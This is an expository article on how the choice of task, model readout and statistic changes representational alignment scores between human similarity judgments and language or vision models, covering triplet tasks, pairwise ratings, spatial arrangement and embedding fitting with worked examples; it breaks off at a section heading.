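# How the Choice of Task and Readout Changes Measured Similarity Between Human and Model Concepts

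## What an alignment score measures and which choices determine it

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as a person and a language model, organise the same things in the same way. To measure it, researchers collect similarity judgments from people, obtain similarities for the same items from a model, and compute an alignment score that reflects how well the two agree. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) used one of the simplest versions of this procedure, in which a rater sees an anchor word and picks whichever of two other words is closer to it in meaning. For the anchor "cat" with the options "rat" and "meow", most people picked "meow". But in all 17 pretrained models (models trained to predict text, with no further training to follow instructions), the internal vector for "cat" was closer to the vector for "rat" than to the one for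 "meow".

Both answers are reasonable, because a rat is the same sort of thing as a cat, a meow is the noise a cat makes, and the question doesn't specify which relation counts as closeness. The same split occurs for "dryer", where people chose "lint" and the vectors favoured "dishwasher". The model loses a point each time, whatever the reason for the disagreement. People may sometimes judge by association where the models' vectors reflect type, though a handful of examples can't establish that.

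Alignment scores have both scientific and practical uses. Cognitive scientists have long used similarity judgments to work out how people organise a domain. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, argue that the method also suits language models, whose internal workings are hard to interpret and often inaccessible to outsiders. For example, when researchers ask language models to rate pairs of colours, the answers yield the colour wheel, although the models learned mostly from text. Engineers hope to use alignment to improve models. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, point out that a vision system may distinguish hundreds of car models yet miss what a car has in common with an aeroplane. After they and their colleagues retrained such systems on human-like judgments, the systems got better at learning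 a category from a single image and at handling unfamiliar kinds of image. But more alignment is not always better. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, cite a U-shaped result in which very aligned and very misaligned models both learned well from few examples, while models in the middle did worse.

### The chain of choices

To compute an alignment score, a researcher has to choose the items, the elicitation task (how to collect the judgments), the readout (how to get similarities out of the model) and the statistic that compares the two. Muttenthaler and colleagues divide the process a little differently, into data, systems, measurements, embeddings and an alignment function, but they describe essentially the same process.

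In the cat example, the items were common words in sets of three. The task was the anchored triplet, which asks which of two items is more similar to a third. The readout was an internal reading, meaning similarities computed from a model's activation vectors. Linhardt's group took it at whichever layer of each model agreed best with people. The statistic was the share of triplets on which the model agreed with the human majority. Each of these choices could have been different. For example, people could have rated the similarity of "cat" and "meow" on a scale of one to seven. The researchers could also have asked the model the question in words and recorded its answer, which would be a behavioural reading.

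The choice of task matters partly because similarity has no single definition, as *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) notes in passing. Choosing a readout involves several smaller choices. According to *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026), the similarity structure can change materially with the layer, how the model splits words into pieces, and whether a category is represented by the vector for its name or by an average over its members. Papers that publish a score often give each of these choices one sentence or none.

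### The basic quantities

A language model represents text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, or long list of numbers, for every token, called the token's hidden state. When a word spans several tokens, researchers have to choose which hidden state represents the word. Linhardt and colleagues used the hidden state of the last token.

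The usual measure of how alike two such vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The angle is measured at the origin, so moving the origin changes it. If every word's vector shares a large common component, every pair scores high. Linhardt's group therefore first subtracted each layer's mean vector, which in most cases slightly raised agreement with people.

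An embedding is a set of coordinates that places each concept at a point, with less similar concepts farther apart. Many authors also use the word for a single vector, as Ramidi and Scharp (2026) do in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* when they write "cat" as [0.1, −0.4, 0.5, …]. An embedding can come straight from a model's activations, or an algorithm can fit one to human judgments by moving points until items that people often choose as similar are close together. The same fitting works on a model's answers. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked each of 77 models 35,000 triplet questions about 128 concepts and fitted a 30-dimensional embedding to each model's answers.

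A similarity matrix is a table giving the similarity of every pair of items in a set. Since dog–wolf and wolf–dog normally get the same entry, n items give n(n − 1)/2 distinct values, which is 15 for six items and 435 for thirty. Neuroscientists tend to tabulate dissimilarities instead, but this makes no important difference.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) takes two similarity matrices over the same items and correlates their entries. If h₁, h₂, … are the human similarities and m₁, m₂, … the model's, listed in the same order of pairs, the Pearson version is

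r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

where h̄ and m̄ are the means. Many studies use the Spearman version, which replaces each value by its rank before correlating, so that only the order of the pairs counts. RSA never compares a coordinate of one system with a coordinate of another. It needs only the relations among items, which is what allows a comparison between a person's ratings and a model's vectors in the first place.

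The squared Procrustes correlation works on the points themselves. It takes two embeddings, shifts each so that its mean sits at zero, then rotates and rescales one until it fits the other as closely as possible:

R² = 1 − min ‖X − cYQ‖² / ‖X‖²

X and Y hold the human and model coordinates, Q is the rotation (reflections allowed), c is the scale factor, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) interpret the score much like r² in ordinary statistics, so .84 means one structure accounts for 84% of the variation in the other. When the two embeddings have different numbers of dimensions, the analyst first has to bring them to a common number, which the definition doesn't specify.

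Choice accuracy is the share of triplets on which the model's choice matches the human choice:

choice accuracy = (number of matching triplets) / (number of triplets)

For an internal reading of an anchored triplet, the option whose vector has the larger cosine similarity to the anchor counts as the model's choice. The human choice is usually the majority's. Guessing gets half of anchored triplets right, but only a third of odd-one-out triplets, where the task is to pick the item least like the other two. The highest achievable score is usually below 100%, because people disagree with one another.

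These statistics are sensitive to different features of the data. Choice accuracy ignores margins, so a similarity of .81 against .80 counts as much as .9 against .1. A Pearson correlation gives the most weight to pairs far from the average. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a sharper conflict between regression and RSA. Suppose one system devotes 99% of its units to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another does the opposite. A regression from one to the other would score them as identical because each contains everything the other does, while RSA would score them as very dissimilar.

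### Six items, one model, several scores

An invented example uses three animals and three tools with ordinary similarity values. The model's values match people's, except that the values for the most and least similar pairs within each category are swapped.

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | .9 | .7 |
| dog–cat | .8 | .8 |
| wolf–cat | .7 | .9 |
| hammer–mallet | .9 | .7 |
| hammer–axe | .8 | .8 |
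| mallet–axe | .7 | .9 |
| each of the nine animal–tool pairs | .1 | .1 |

The first score is the Pearson correlation over all 15 pairs. Both columns have a mean of .38, so the within-category values deviate from it by .52, .42 and .32, and each cross-category value by −.28. The squared deviations sum to 1.804 for both people and the model, because the two columns contain the same numbers in a different order. The products of the paired deviations sum to 1.724. Dividing 1.724 by 1.804 gives r ≈ .96, which most readers would take for near-perfect agreement.

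The swap barely changes the score because it reduces a total of 1.804 by only .08. Nearly all the variation in the human matrix comes from the difference between high within-category values and low cross-category ones. A cruder model that gave .8 to every within-category pair, and so had no information about which animals resemble which, would score .99, higher than the model in the table.

The same numbers also give odd-one-out choices for the 20 possible triplets of the six items. In 18 triplets, two items come from one category and one from the other, so the odd one out is the lone animal or tool for both people and the model. They disagree on the other two triplets, one all animals and one all tools. Among dog, wolf and cat, people's closest pair is dog–wolf, so their odd one out is the cat, whereas the model's closest pair is wolf–cat, so its odd one out is the dog. The model's accuracy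 is therefore 90% overall but zero on the two within-category triplets.

| What enters the comparison | Statistic | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 pairs | Pearson correlation | .96 |
| All 15 pairs | Spearman correlation | .85 |
| All six items, similarities read as cosines between unit vectors | Squared Procrustes correlation | .90 |
| All 20 triplets | Odd-one-out accuracy | 90% |
| The 2 within-category triplets | Odd-one-out accuracy | 0% |
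| The 3 animal pairs | Pearson correlation | −1 |

The same model can score very well or very badly even when the people, the task and the readout stay the same. This model is good enough for a reader who only wants to know whether it separates living things from artefacts. But it groups animals in the opposite way from people, and a reader can't tell this from the .96.

Real item sets are lopsided in the same way. Suresh and colleagues used 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, and 910 of the 4,060 possible triplets (22%) stay inside a category. With ten categories of equal size, the share would be under 1%, and a random sample of triplets would provide almost no information about similarities within any category.

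Actual models show something like the six-item pattern. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) examined the vectors of more than 40 language models for 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from classic psychology experiments. Clusters of those vectors matched the human categories well above chance, scoring about .55 at the average model's best layer, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The match within categories was much poorer. For most models, the correlation with people's ratings of how typical each item was (a robin is a more typical bird than a bat is) was below .2. The two figures are different statistics, so the drop from .55 to .2 has no exact meaning, but these models, like the one in the example, find the categories and miss much of their internal order.

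The effect of item choice is clearer when the statistic stays the same. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports odd-one-out judgments on three kinds of image triplet. On triplets that tested category boundaries, image classifiers and models trained on paired images and text scored between 82% and 94%, around the 89% at which people agreed with each other. One of the classifiers, ViT-B, scored only 36% on triplets drawn from broadly different categories, close to the 33% expected from guessing, and 46% on fine distinctions within a category. People also agreed less on these triplets (62% on the broad ones and 66% on the fine ones), which explains part of the drop, but their agreement stayed well above chance. ViT-B did worst on the broad distinctions, the opposite of the invented model, so no rule of thumb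 reliably predicts which items will raise a model's score.

The choice of statistic may matter less than the choice of items. Across 77 models, Studdiford and colleagues found that RSA scores closely tracked squared Procrustes correlations. This is expected if both statistics depend mostly on the same large contrasts, as they do in the six-item case, so their agreement is weak evidence about fine structure. Different statistics don't always agree, either. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models agreed fairly well with people when the researchers compared the two sets of judgments directly, but substantially less when they compared them by RSA.

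The best side-by-side measurement of the two effects comes from speech, where vowel acoustics provide a reference independent of the models. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) compared 27 representations of vowels, ranging from trained speech models to untrained networks. RSA, Procrustes and a third common measure ranked the 27 in nearly the same order, although they agreed less when the untrained controls were excluded. Trained models beat simple acoustic features by about .05, but that advantage differed by .146 on average between two random draws of five vowel categories, more than twice the effect. Merging 28 English vowel categories into 12 raised every score, by .12 for the six weakest representations and by only .03 for the six strongest. These magnitudes may not carry over to concepts, but there too the items are fixed before there is a matrix to compare,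 so no statistic can recover a distinction the items leave out.

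## Asking people for distances: pairwise ratings and spatial arrangement

The human side of an alignment score usually starts as a similarity matrix, and the most direct way to fill it in is to ask people to rate every pair of items. Verheyen, White and Storms (2020), in *A Comparison of the Spatial Arrangement Method and the Total-Set Pairwise Rating Method*, cite a count in which 65% of the similarity data sets in research on word meaning came from pairwise ratings. The main alternative is to have people arrange the items on a screen, with similar items close together. This is much quicker, but psychologists disagree about how the screen's two dimensions affect the answers.

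### Rating every pair

The rater sees two items, such as a robin and a penguin, and rates their similarity, often from 1 (very dissimilar) to 9 (very similar). The rater does this for every pair, in random order. To get dissimilarities, the researcher can subtract each rating from 10 and then average the results for each pair over raters. For n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows quickly, from 66 for 12 items to 4,950 for 100.

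Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012) point out in *Inverse MDS* that a rater's idea of what deserves a 6 can drift in a session that long, because earlier judgments are no longer in view for comparison. At the start of the session, a rater who has seen only two pairs also doesn't know how dissimilar the rest will be. The "total-set" version of the task therefore keeps the whole set on the screen and puts a border around the two items to rate.

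Showing people the whole set may help them use the scale consistently, but it can also change their judgments. A cat and a dog may look more alike when a bird is beside them. People also tend to spread their ratings across the full scale, whatever they are judging. Nosofsky and Osth (2026), in *A multidimensional-scaling study of images from diverse everyday-object categories*, wanted to know whether apples resemble one another more than lamps do. They worried that people who rated one category at a time would use the full scale for each, so they picked the category at random from a pool of 36 on every trial. Mean similarity within a category ranged from 3.6 for lamps to 5.9 for backpacks on a nine-point scale.

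They deliberately left out pairs that crossed categories. Someone who has just compared a loaf of bread with a lamp will probably rate any two loaves near the top of the scale, and the differences among loaves will disappear from the ratings. The choice of items thus affects both which pairs enter the matrix and the number each pair gets.

### Arranging items on a surface

Goldstone (1994), in *An efficient method for obtaining similarity data*, had people drag items around a computer screen so that more similar items were closer together. For n items, slightly more than n movements yield all n(n − 1)/2 pairwise distances, because moving one item changes its distance to every other item. White, Daggett and Hout (2024), in *Similarity ratings for basic-level categories from the Nosofsky et al. (2018) database*, estimate that 12 items take 5 to 10 minutes to rate in pairs and 2 to 3 minutes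 to arrange.

Arranging items on a screen can distort people's judgments because the screen has only two dimensions. Suppose a person thinks four items are all equally different from one another. Three of them can sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but no position on the screen puts the fourth as far from each corner as the corners are from one another. If the person settles for a square, the two diagonal pairs end up about 1.4 times as far apart as the four pairs along the sides, although the person meant no such difference. In three dimensions, all four items could be equally far apart, at the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

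Kriegeskorte and Mur collect several arrangements from the same person, a method they call multi-arrangement. The person first arranges the whole set. A program then selects a subset for the next trial, concentrating on the pairs with the weakest evidence so far. These are mostly pairs placed close together, because a slip of the mouse can obscure the difference between two faces but hardly affects the distance between a face and a hammer. When a later trial contains only faces, the person can spread them over the whole screen. A centimetre therefore represents a different degree of dissimilarity on each trial, so only the ratios of distances within a trial can be compared across trials.

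There are two ways to turn the arrangements into one matrix. The simple way rescales them to match and takes a weighted average for each pair. The other is inverse multidimensional scaling. Ordinary multidimensional scaling (MDS) takes a dissimilarity matrix and looks for positions in a few dimensions whose distances reproduce it as closely as possible. The inverse procedure starts from the flat arrangements and looks for the matrix behind them:

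1. Take the weighted average as a first estimate of the matrix.
2. Use ordinary MDS to predict how someone with that matrix would arrange each subset.
3. Compare the predictions with the actual arrangements, and adjust the matrix to shrink the errors.
4. Repeat from step 2.

In a simulation with the four equidistant items, one arrangement of all four and one of three were enough to recover the tetrahedron exactly. Kriegeskorte and Mur don't guarantee that the procedure converges in general.

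In their small test with people, four volunteers judged 12 shapes in two sessions a few days apart, using multi-arrangement and two slower methods that treat every pair separately. In one slower method they set the distance between two shapes along a bar, and in the other they sorted all 66 pairs along a single scale of dissimilarity. Agreement between sessions was .92 or .93 for each method. The two slower methods agreed with each other at .96, while multi-arrangement agreed with them at .85 to .89. This agreement is good, but the gap suggests that arranging changed people's answers somewhat, even for simple shapes. The matrices came from the weighted average, so inverse MDS was not tested with people.

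Multi-arrangement makes large sets feasible. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) used it to get judgments from 16 people on all 4,560 pairs of 96 photographs, again by rescaling and averaging.

### The two methods on the same concepts

Verheyen, White and Storms compared single arrangements with total-set ratings. In their first study, 48 students in Leuven judged photographs of birds, vegetables, vehicles and sports, with the 16 most familiar items in each category. Each student rated two of the categories and arranged the other two, so 24 people judged each category by each method. All 16 pictures stayed in view under both methods, so the visible context can't explain any difference between them.

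Rating the 120 pairs of a category took a little over seven minutes on average. Arranging the same pictures was about 2.3 times faster, at a little over three minutes, but the averaged arrangements were less reliable. To measure reliability, the researchers split the participants into random halves, correlated the two halves' average matrices and adjusted the result for the size of the full group. Mean reliability across categories was .96 for ratings and .88 for arrangements. The researchers would have needed about 84 people arranging, instead of 24, to match the ratings' reliability.

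| Category | Reliability of ratings | Reliability of arrangements | Correlation, group averages | Mean correlation, individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | .97 | .89 | .87 | .36 |
| Vegetables | .94 | .83 | .91 | .27 |
| Vehicles | .98 | .94 | .95 | .51 |
| Birds | .96 | .86 | .90 | .32 |

Group-averaged matrices from the two methods correlated at .87 to .95, about as high as the reliabilities allow, but individual matrices correlated at only .27 to .51. The choice of method therefore makes little difference when a researcher averages over 24 people, but it matters when comparing a model with a particular person.

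It's tempting to conclude that a person gives different answers on the two tasks, but the design can't show this. No student judged the same category both ways, so each individual correlation compares two different students, and students disagreed a good deal even on the same task. The Spearman–Brown formula, which links the reliability R of an average over k people to the typical correlation r between two of them, shows how much:

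r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

For sports, this gives a correlation of about .57 between two raters and .25 between two arrangers. If both tasks measured the same thing, a rater and an arranger should correlate at roughly the geometric mean, √(.57 × .25) ≈ .38, and the observed value was .36. For vegetables, vehicles and birds, the formula predicts .26, .51 and .32, and the observed values were .27, .51 and .32. Disagreement among students is therefore enough to explain the low individual correlations, which don't show how well one person's two matrices would match.

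### Spatial structure and shared features

The distribution of each person's distances gives better evidence of distortion. Its skewness, a measure of how lopsided it is, is positive when a few distances lie far above the rest and negative when a few lie far below.

Suppose people judge similarity by shared features, such as "has wings" or "runs on rails", and 16 items fall into four tight clusters of four. Then 24 pairs are close and 96 are far apart. If the close pairs have distance 0 and the others distance 1, the skewness of the distances is −1.5. If the 16 items are instead spread evenly over a flat surface in a four-by-four grid, most distances are short or middling, only a few pairs near opposite corners are very far apart, and the skewness is about +.28.

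In the Leuven study, mean skewness was −1.07 for individual ratings and +.32 for individual arrangements. The arrangements' skewness was close to that of a plain grid, which contains no information about similarity. The students must have done more than leave the pictures in rows, because the averages were so reliable. But even people who think in clusters tend to fill the available space, and filling it evenly produces positive skewness.

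Verheyen, White and Storms reject the possibility that the ratings are the distorted ones, citing an earlier comparison in Verheyen, Voorspoels and colleagues (2016), *Caveats for the spatial arrangement method*. In that comparison, ratings had positive skewness for simple perceptual items and negative skewness for concepts, whereas arrangements had positive skewness for both. It's hard to trust a method to reveal a domain's structure if it gives the same kind of structure for every domain.

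The other statistic they used, centrality, concerns nearest neighbours. If Nₑ is the number of items whose nearest neighbour is item e, then for m items

C = (1/m) Σ Nₑ²

If every item is the nearest neighbour of exactly one other, C is 1. If a robin were the nearest neighbour of all 15 other birds, C would be about 14. Feature structures allow such hubs because a typical bird shares something with almost every other bird. On a flat surface, items that crowd around a hub soon become closer to one another than to the hub, so C stays low. Researchers usually take a value above 2 as a sign of feature structure. As expected, C was higher on average for ratings (1.90) than for arrangements (1.63), but three-quarters of the individual rating matrices also fell below 2. The case for a spatial bias therefore depends mostly on skewness.

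Averaging across participants removes much of the bias, probably because different people arrange the items by different properties, so a pair stays close in the average only if most people put it close. The skewness of the averaged arrangements was −.87, compared with −1.30 for the averaged ratings. For most purposes the averaged matrix is more useful than an individual's, though it doesn't look like what a typical participant produced.

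Extra arrangements from the same person don't have this effect. In a later study, Verheyen, White and Storms had students arrange six subsets of each category, with half the items in each. Reliability rose, but individual skewness stayed positive (.24), and the group averages correlated with ratings at only .77 to .87. The study only partly tested Kriegeskorte and Mur's procedure, because the subsets weren't chosen adaptively and the researchers averaged the distances without rescaling them.

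### Whether a flat surface hides dimensions

Birds differ in size, habitat, diet and much else, but someone arranging them on a flat screen can properly show only two of these at once. Verheyen and colleagues argued in 2016 that spatial arrangement is therefore biased against structures with many dimensions. Still, a group can convey more dimensions than any one of its members. If one person arranges birds by size and habitat and another by habitat and diet, the averaged distances reflect all three.

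*The spatial arrangement method of measuring similarity can capture high-dimensional, semantic structures* (Richie, White and colleagues, 2020) tested whether arrangements can capture more than two dimensions, using eight categories of 20 to 30 words. In the study, 54 students arranged every category, and 365 people online each rated pairs from one category. To count dimensions, the researchers hid a random 20% of the averaged distances, fitted MDS solutions with one to five dimensions to the rest, and checked how well each solution predicted the hidden values. For the arrangements, solutions with at least three dimensions predicted better than two-dimensional ones in seven of the eight categories. For the ratings, this was true in only six categories, but in those six the best solutions had more dimensions than they did for the arrangements (for birds, five rather than three).

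A second experiment used personality adjectives, which are known to vary mainly along five dimensions, the "Big Five", such as extraversion and agreeableness. Another 58 students arranged 60 of these adjectives, 25 at a time over ten trials. Richie and colleagues fitted a five-dimensional solution to the averaged distances and rotated it to match published Big Five scores. The matched dimensions correlated at .71 to .91. The test was favourable, because they had chosen adjectives spread evenly over the five factors and used the best-fitting rotation. Even so, this result would be very unlikely if the flat arrangements had lost all information beyond two dimensions.

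But this reply holds only if different people arrange by different dimensions. Richie and colleagues concede that if nearly everyone uses the same two salient properties, the average will miss the others too. They think this is a likely reason their averaged arrangements and ratings correlated at only .71. Both sets of averages had reliabilities above .9, so noise explains little of the shortfall. A model that reproduced the ratings perfectly would therefore correlate at only about .71 with the arrangements.

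The .71 is well below the .87 to .95 from Leuven. This may be partly because Richie and colleagues compared students of about 20 with online raters who averaged 33, whereas the Leuven students did both tasks. The items also differed, with one group using words and the other photographs.

Two of the original critics, Verheyen and Storms, later compared the methods on twelve categories in *Whether the Pairwise Rating Method and the Spatial Arrangement Method yield comparable dimensionalities* (2021). They found no consistent difference in the number of dimensions, but the number depended heavily on the procedure for choosing it. Nosofsky and Osth had the same problem with ratings alone, where one standard criterion (AIC) favoured four dimensions and another (BIC) favoured two for the same data. These results seem to weaken the charge that arrangement systematically yields too few dimensions,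 as well as any argument that depends on an exact count.

### How many items and how many people

Spatial arrangement takes less time per person than pairwise rating but needs more people to reach the same reliability. The total time is the time per person multiplied by the number of people. Each row below uses the times and reliabilities that Verheyen, White and Storms report to calculate what it takes to match the reliability of 24 raters.

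| Items | Minutes to rate | Minutes to arrange | Arrangers needed | Total hours, rating | Total hours, arranging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (sports) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 66 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 16 (mean of four categories) | 7.4 | 3.1 | 84 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 24 (vehicles) | 12.4 | 4.3 | 107 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| 32 (birds) | 23.0 | 7.1 | 77 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Each set size other than 16 was tested with only one category, so the exact size at which arrangement starts to take less total participant time than ratings is uncertain. Still, for sets of up to about 30 items, ratings take less total time to reach very high reliability. Arrangement makes more sense when many participants are available for a few minutes each, or when a reliability of .80 is enough, since 24 arrangers exceeded that for every set.

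Raters can also save time by each judging a different random half of the pairs. This cut the time nearly in half, reliability was still .89 to .95, and the average ratings correlated with the full ratings at .92 or more. For concepts, ratings are also the safer choice for studying individuals or finding out whether a domain has a spatial or a feature structure.

With hundreds of items, one person cannot rate every pair. *The Pictures by Category and Similarity (PiCS) database* (Robbins, Hout and colleagues, 2025) covered 1,200 images from 20 categories, or 719,400 pairs, by having 334 people arrange 36 images at a time according to visual similarity. Other people then rated some of the pairs directly. Within categories, the distances correlated only weakly with the ratings, from .04 for birds to .40 for candy, with a median of about .20. The comparison used raw ratings from individuals, which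 lowers correlations, but Robbins and colleagues suspect that mixing categories in each set also contributed. When a few birds appear among guitars and teddy bears, people put the birds in one spot, and the small distances between them are mostly placement error.

Arranging one category at a time avoids this but leaves each category on its own scale. *SOLID*, a database of 3,498 object images in 201 sets, addresses the scale problem by using both methods. People first arranged the images within each set, then rated sample pairs from all the sets, and these ratings were used to put the distances on a common scale. In a later memory test, people were better at telling an image they had seen from a similar one when the two were farther apart on that scale.

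## Asking people for choices and words: triplets and verbal reports

Two people who agree about how alike a cat and a dog are may still rate the pair 6 and 8, because they use the rating scale differently. Asking people which two of three items are most alike avoids this problem. According to *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), people also don't need conscious access to the degree of similarity to make this choice. For verbal reports, people describe items or list their properties one at a time, without comparing them, and the researcher works out the similarities from the words.

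### Anchored and odd-one-out triplets

Answering an odd-one-out triplet amounts to finding the closest of three pairs and naming the item left over, whereas an anchored triplet compares only the two pairs that include the anchor. Suppose a person's similarities for three items are AB = .6, AC = .5 and BC = .8. A consistent person would answer as follows:

| Question | Answer | What the answer establishes |
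|---|---|---|
| Which of A, B and C is the odd one out? | A | BC > AB and BC > AC |
| Is B or C more similar to A? | B | AB > AC |
| Is A or C more similar to B? | C | BC > AB |
| Is A or B more similar to C? | B | BC > AC |

A is the odd one out because B and C are the closest pair. When A is the anchor, the person has to choose between B and C, and picks B. This choice can't be predicted from the odd-one-out answer, since A would still be the odd one out if AB were .5 and AC were .6, but the person would then pick C.

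An odd-one-out answer therefore yields two inequalities, and an anchored answer yields one. The three anchored questions together give the complete order, BC > AB > AC, but require three trials instead of one. Repeating the odd-one-out question would never reveal that order if the person answered consistently. Ten images form 120 sets of three, so covering every anchor takes 360 trials, the number that *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling of High Resolution Naturalistic Images Using Stable Diffusion* (2024) gives for ten variations of one object.

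A model can also do well on one format and badly on the other. If a model has AB = .5, AC = .6 and BC = .8, it picks the same odd one out as the person, A, but wrongly picks C over B when A is the anchor. If it has AB = .9, AC = .5 and BC = .8, it picks the right item when A is the anchor but the wrong odd one out, C.

People may also think differently in the two tasks. An appendix to *VICE* (2022) suggests that a reference item influences which features people use to judge the options. With no reference item, they have to compare all three pairs, which may lead them to consider more properties. This is speculation, but it's plausible, since someone who sees "cat" as the reference item may start thinking about what cats do before looking at the options.

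Studdiford and colleagues compared odd-one-out judgments from people with anchored judgments from models. They call the two formats equivalent and report that both produce comparable embeddings. That is a reasonable defence of their comparison, because over thousands of trials both formats provide evidence about the same ordering of pairs, but it doesn't make individual answers interchangeable.

Neither format directly compares two pairs that have no item in common. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) formalises an anchored choice as an ordering of two dissimilarities that share a reference item. People are never asked whether a dog is closer to a wolf than a hammer is to a mallet, so the researcher has to infer this from chains of other comparisons. Researchers can get more comparisons from each trial by having people rank several items by their similarity to one reference.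 Ranking eight items gives 28 anchored comparisons.

### From choices to a matrix

With a small set of items, a researcher can get a similarity matrix just by counting. Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) did this in *From photos to sketches* for pictures of 42 kinds of object, defining the similarity of two objects as the share of trials in which people kept them together and rejected the third item.

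These shares depend on the rest of the set. In the earlier example of three animals and three tools, people's similarities were .9 for dog–wolf, .8 for dog–cat and .7 for wolf–cat. If people always keep the closest pair together, dog and wolf stay together in all four of their triplets, so their similarity is 1. Dog and cat stay together in the three triplets that include a tool but not in the one that includes the wolf, so they get .75. Wolf and cat also get .75, and the difference between .8 and .7 disappears. With 30 tools in the set instead of three, both pairs would get about .97, and the dog–wolf pair would barely stand out. Real choices are noisier, which preserves some of the differences, but dissimilar items still push the similarities within a category towards the top of the scale.

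Counting also requires many trials. The 45 objects in *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations* form 14,190 odd-one-out triplets, a manageable number. The 1,854 objects in THINGS, a widely used collection of photographs of nameable things, form 1.06 billion. For a set that large, researchers collect judgments for a small sample of the triplets and fit an embedding that predicts the rest.

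### Fitting an embedding

Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, developed the method that researchers have used most with THINGS, called sparse positive similarity embedding. Each object i gets a vector of coordinates xᵢ, none of them negative. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their vectors:

S(i, j) = Σ xᵢf · xⱼf, summed over the dimensions f

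The model turns the three similarities in a triplet into the probability that a person will keep each pair together. For the pair BC,

P(BC) = exp(S(B, C)) / [exp(S(A, B)) + exp(S(A, C)) + exp(S(B, C))]

With similarities of .6 for AB, .5 for AC and .8 for BC, this gives BC a probability of only .39, against .32 for AB and .29 for AC. If all three similarities were ten times as large, BC's probability would be .84. The lengths of the vectors can vary, so the model can represent how decisively people choose as well as which pair they prefer.

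To fit the coordinates, an algorithm adjusts them to minimise

loss = −Σ log P(chosen pair) + λ Σ xᵢf

The first sum runs over the trials in the training data and is large when the model gave low probability to what people chose. A probability of .39 for the chosen pair adds .94 to the loss, and a probability of .84 adds .17. The second sum runs over all the coordinates and penalises large ones, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. It pushes most coordinates to zero, so each object has nonzero values on only a few dimensions. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and, after fitting 1.45 million judgments, kept 49, of which the median object used 14.

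Sparse, non-negative coordinates are easier to interpret, because a dimension can only add to the similarity of objects that have it. Some of the 49 dimensions seem to correspond to categories such as animals, and others to properties such as being made of metal or being red. The number of dimensions is less meaningful, because the algorithm tends to merge dimensions that are nearly identical. Merging two of them lowers their penalty by about 30% and hardly changes any similarity.

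Anchored choices need a different formula. Suresh and colleagues used the crowd-kernel model for 3,600 anchored judgments on 30 words, 200 from each of 18 people. If d(A, B) is the distance between A and B, the probability of choosing B over C when A is the anchor is

P(B | A) = (μ + d(A, C)²) / (2μ + d(A, B)² + d(A, C)²)

where μ is a constant that keeps the model from being too certain. If C is twice as far from A as B is, with distances of 2 and 1 and μ = .5, people should choose B 75% of the time. They fitted a three-dimensional embedding to 90% of the judgments.

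The number of judgments required depends on the number of items, n, and dimensions, d. Studdiford and colleagues calculated that 128 concepts in 30 dimensions need at least about 26,900 triplets, or roughly n · d · log₂ n. By the same rule, 1,854 objects in 66 dimensions would need about 1.3 million, which is about 0.1% of the roughly one billion possible triplets.

### The THINGS judgments

*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) includes 4.70 million odd-one-out judgments from 12,340 people online. Each trial showed three unlabeled photographs, and the instructions didn't define what would make an object odd. The median response took under three seconds. Participants were paid ten cents per 20 trials, so the total would have been about $28,000, including payment for the 15% of judgments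 that the researchers later discarded for poor quality.

The resulting embedding has 66 dimensions. An earlier version, fitted to fewer than a third as many judgments, had 49. The researchers had predicted from subsets of the earlier data that the number would level off at about 67. Some of the new dimensions come from splitting old ones, such as one that mixed "plant-related" and "green". Others are narrower, such as dessert instead of food.

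The embedding correctly predicted 64.1% of the choices left out of the fitting, while guessing would get 33.3%. The noise ceiling was about 68%. A model gives a single answer to each triplet, so it does best by giving the majority's answer, and the ceiling is the average share of people who chose that answer. The embedding's improvement over guessing was therefore almost nine-tenths of the largest improvement possible.

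The ceiling is low mainly because people differ. When the same person saw a triplet twice, they gave the same answer about 86% of the time. This is an upper bound, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 trials later and people may have remembered their first answer. Still, the gap between 68% and 86% suggests that many disagreements reflect stable differences between people. A model that matched one person perfectly would therefore disagree with some of the pooled judgments.

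In another test, Zheng and colleagues checked whether a sparse sample of triplets is enough. They chose 48 objects, each from a different category, and collected all 17,296 possible triplets. They then refitted the embedding without any triplet that contained two or more of the 48, so the similarities between these objects had to be estimated from their comparisons with other objects. The predicted pair similarities correlated at .90 with those from the complete data. This is strong evidence that sparse sampling works for comparisons between categories.

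### The third item and the missing comparisons

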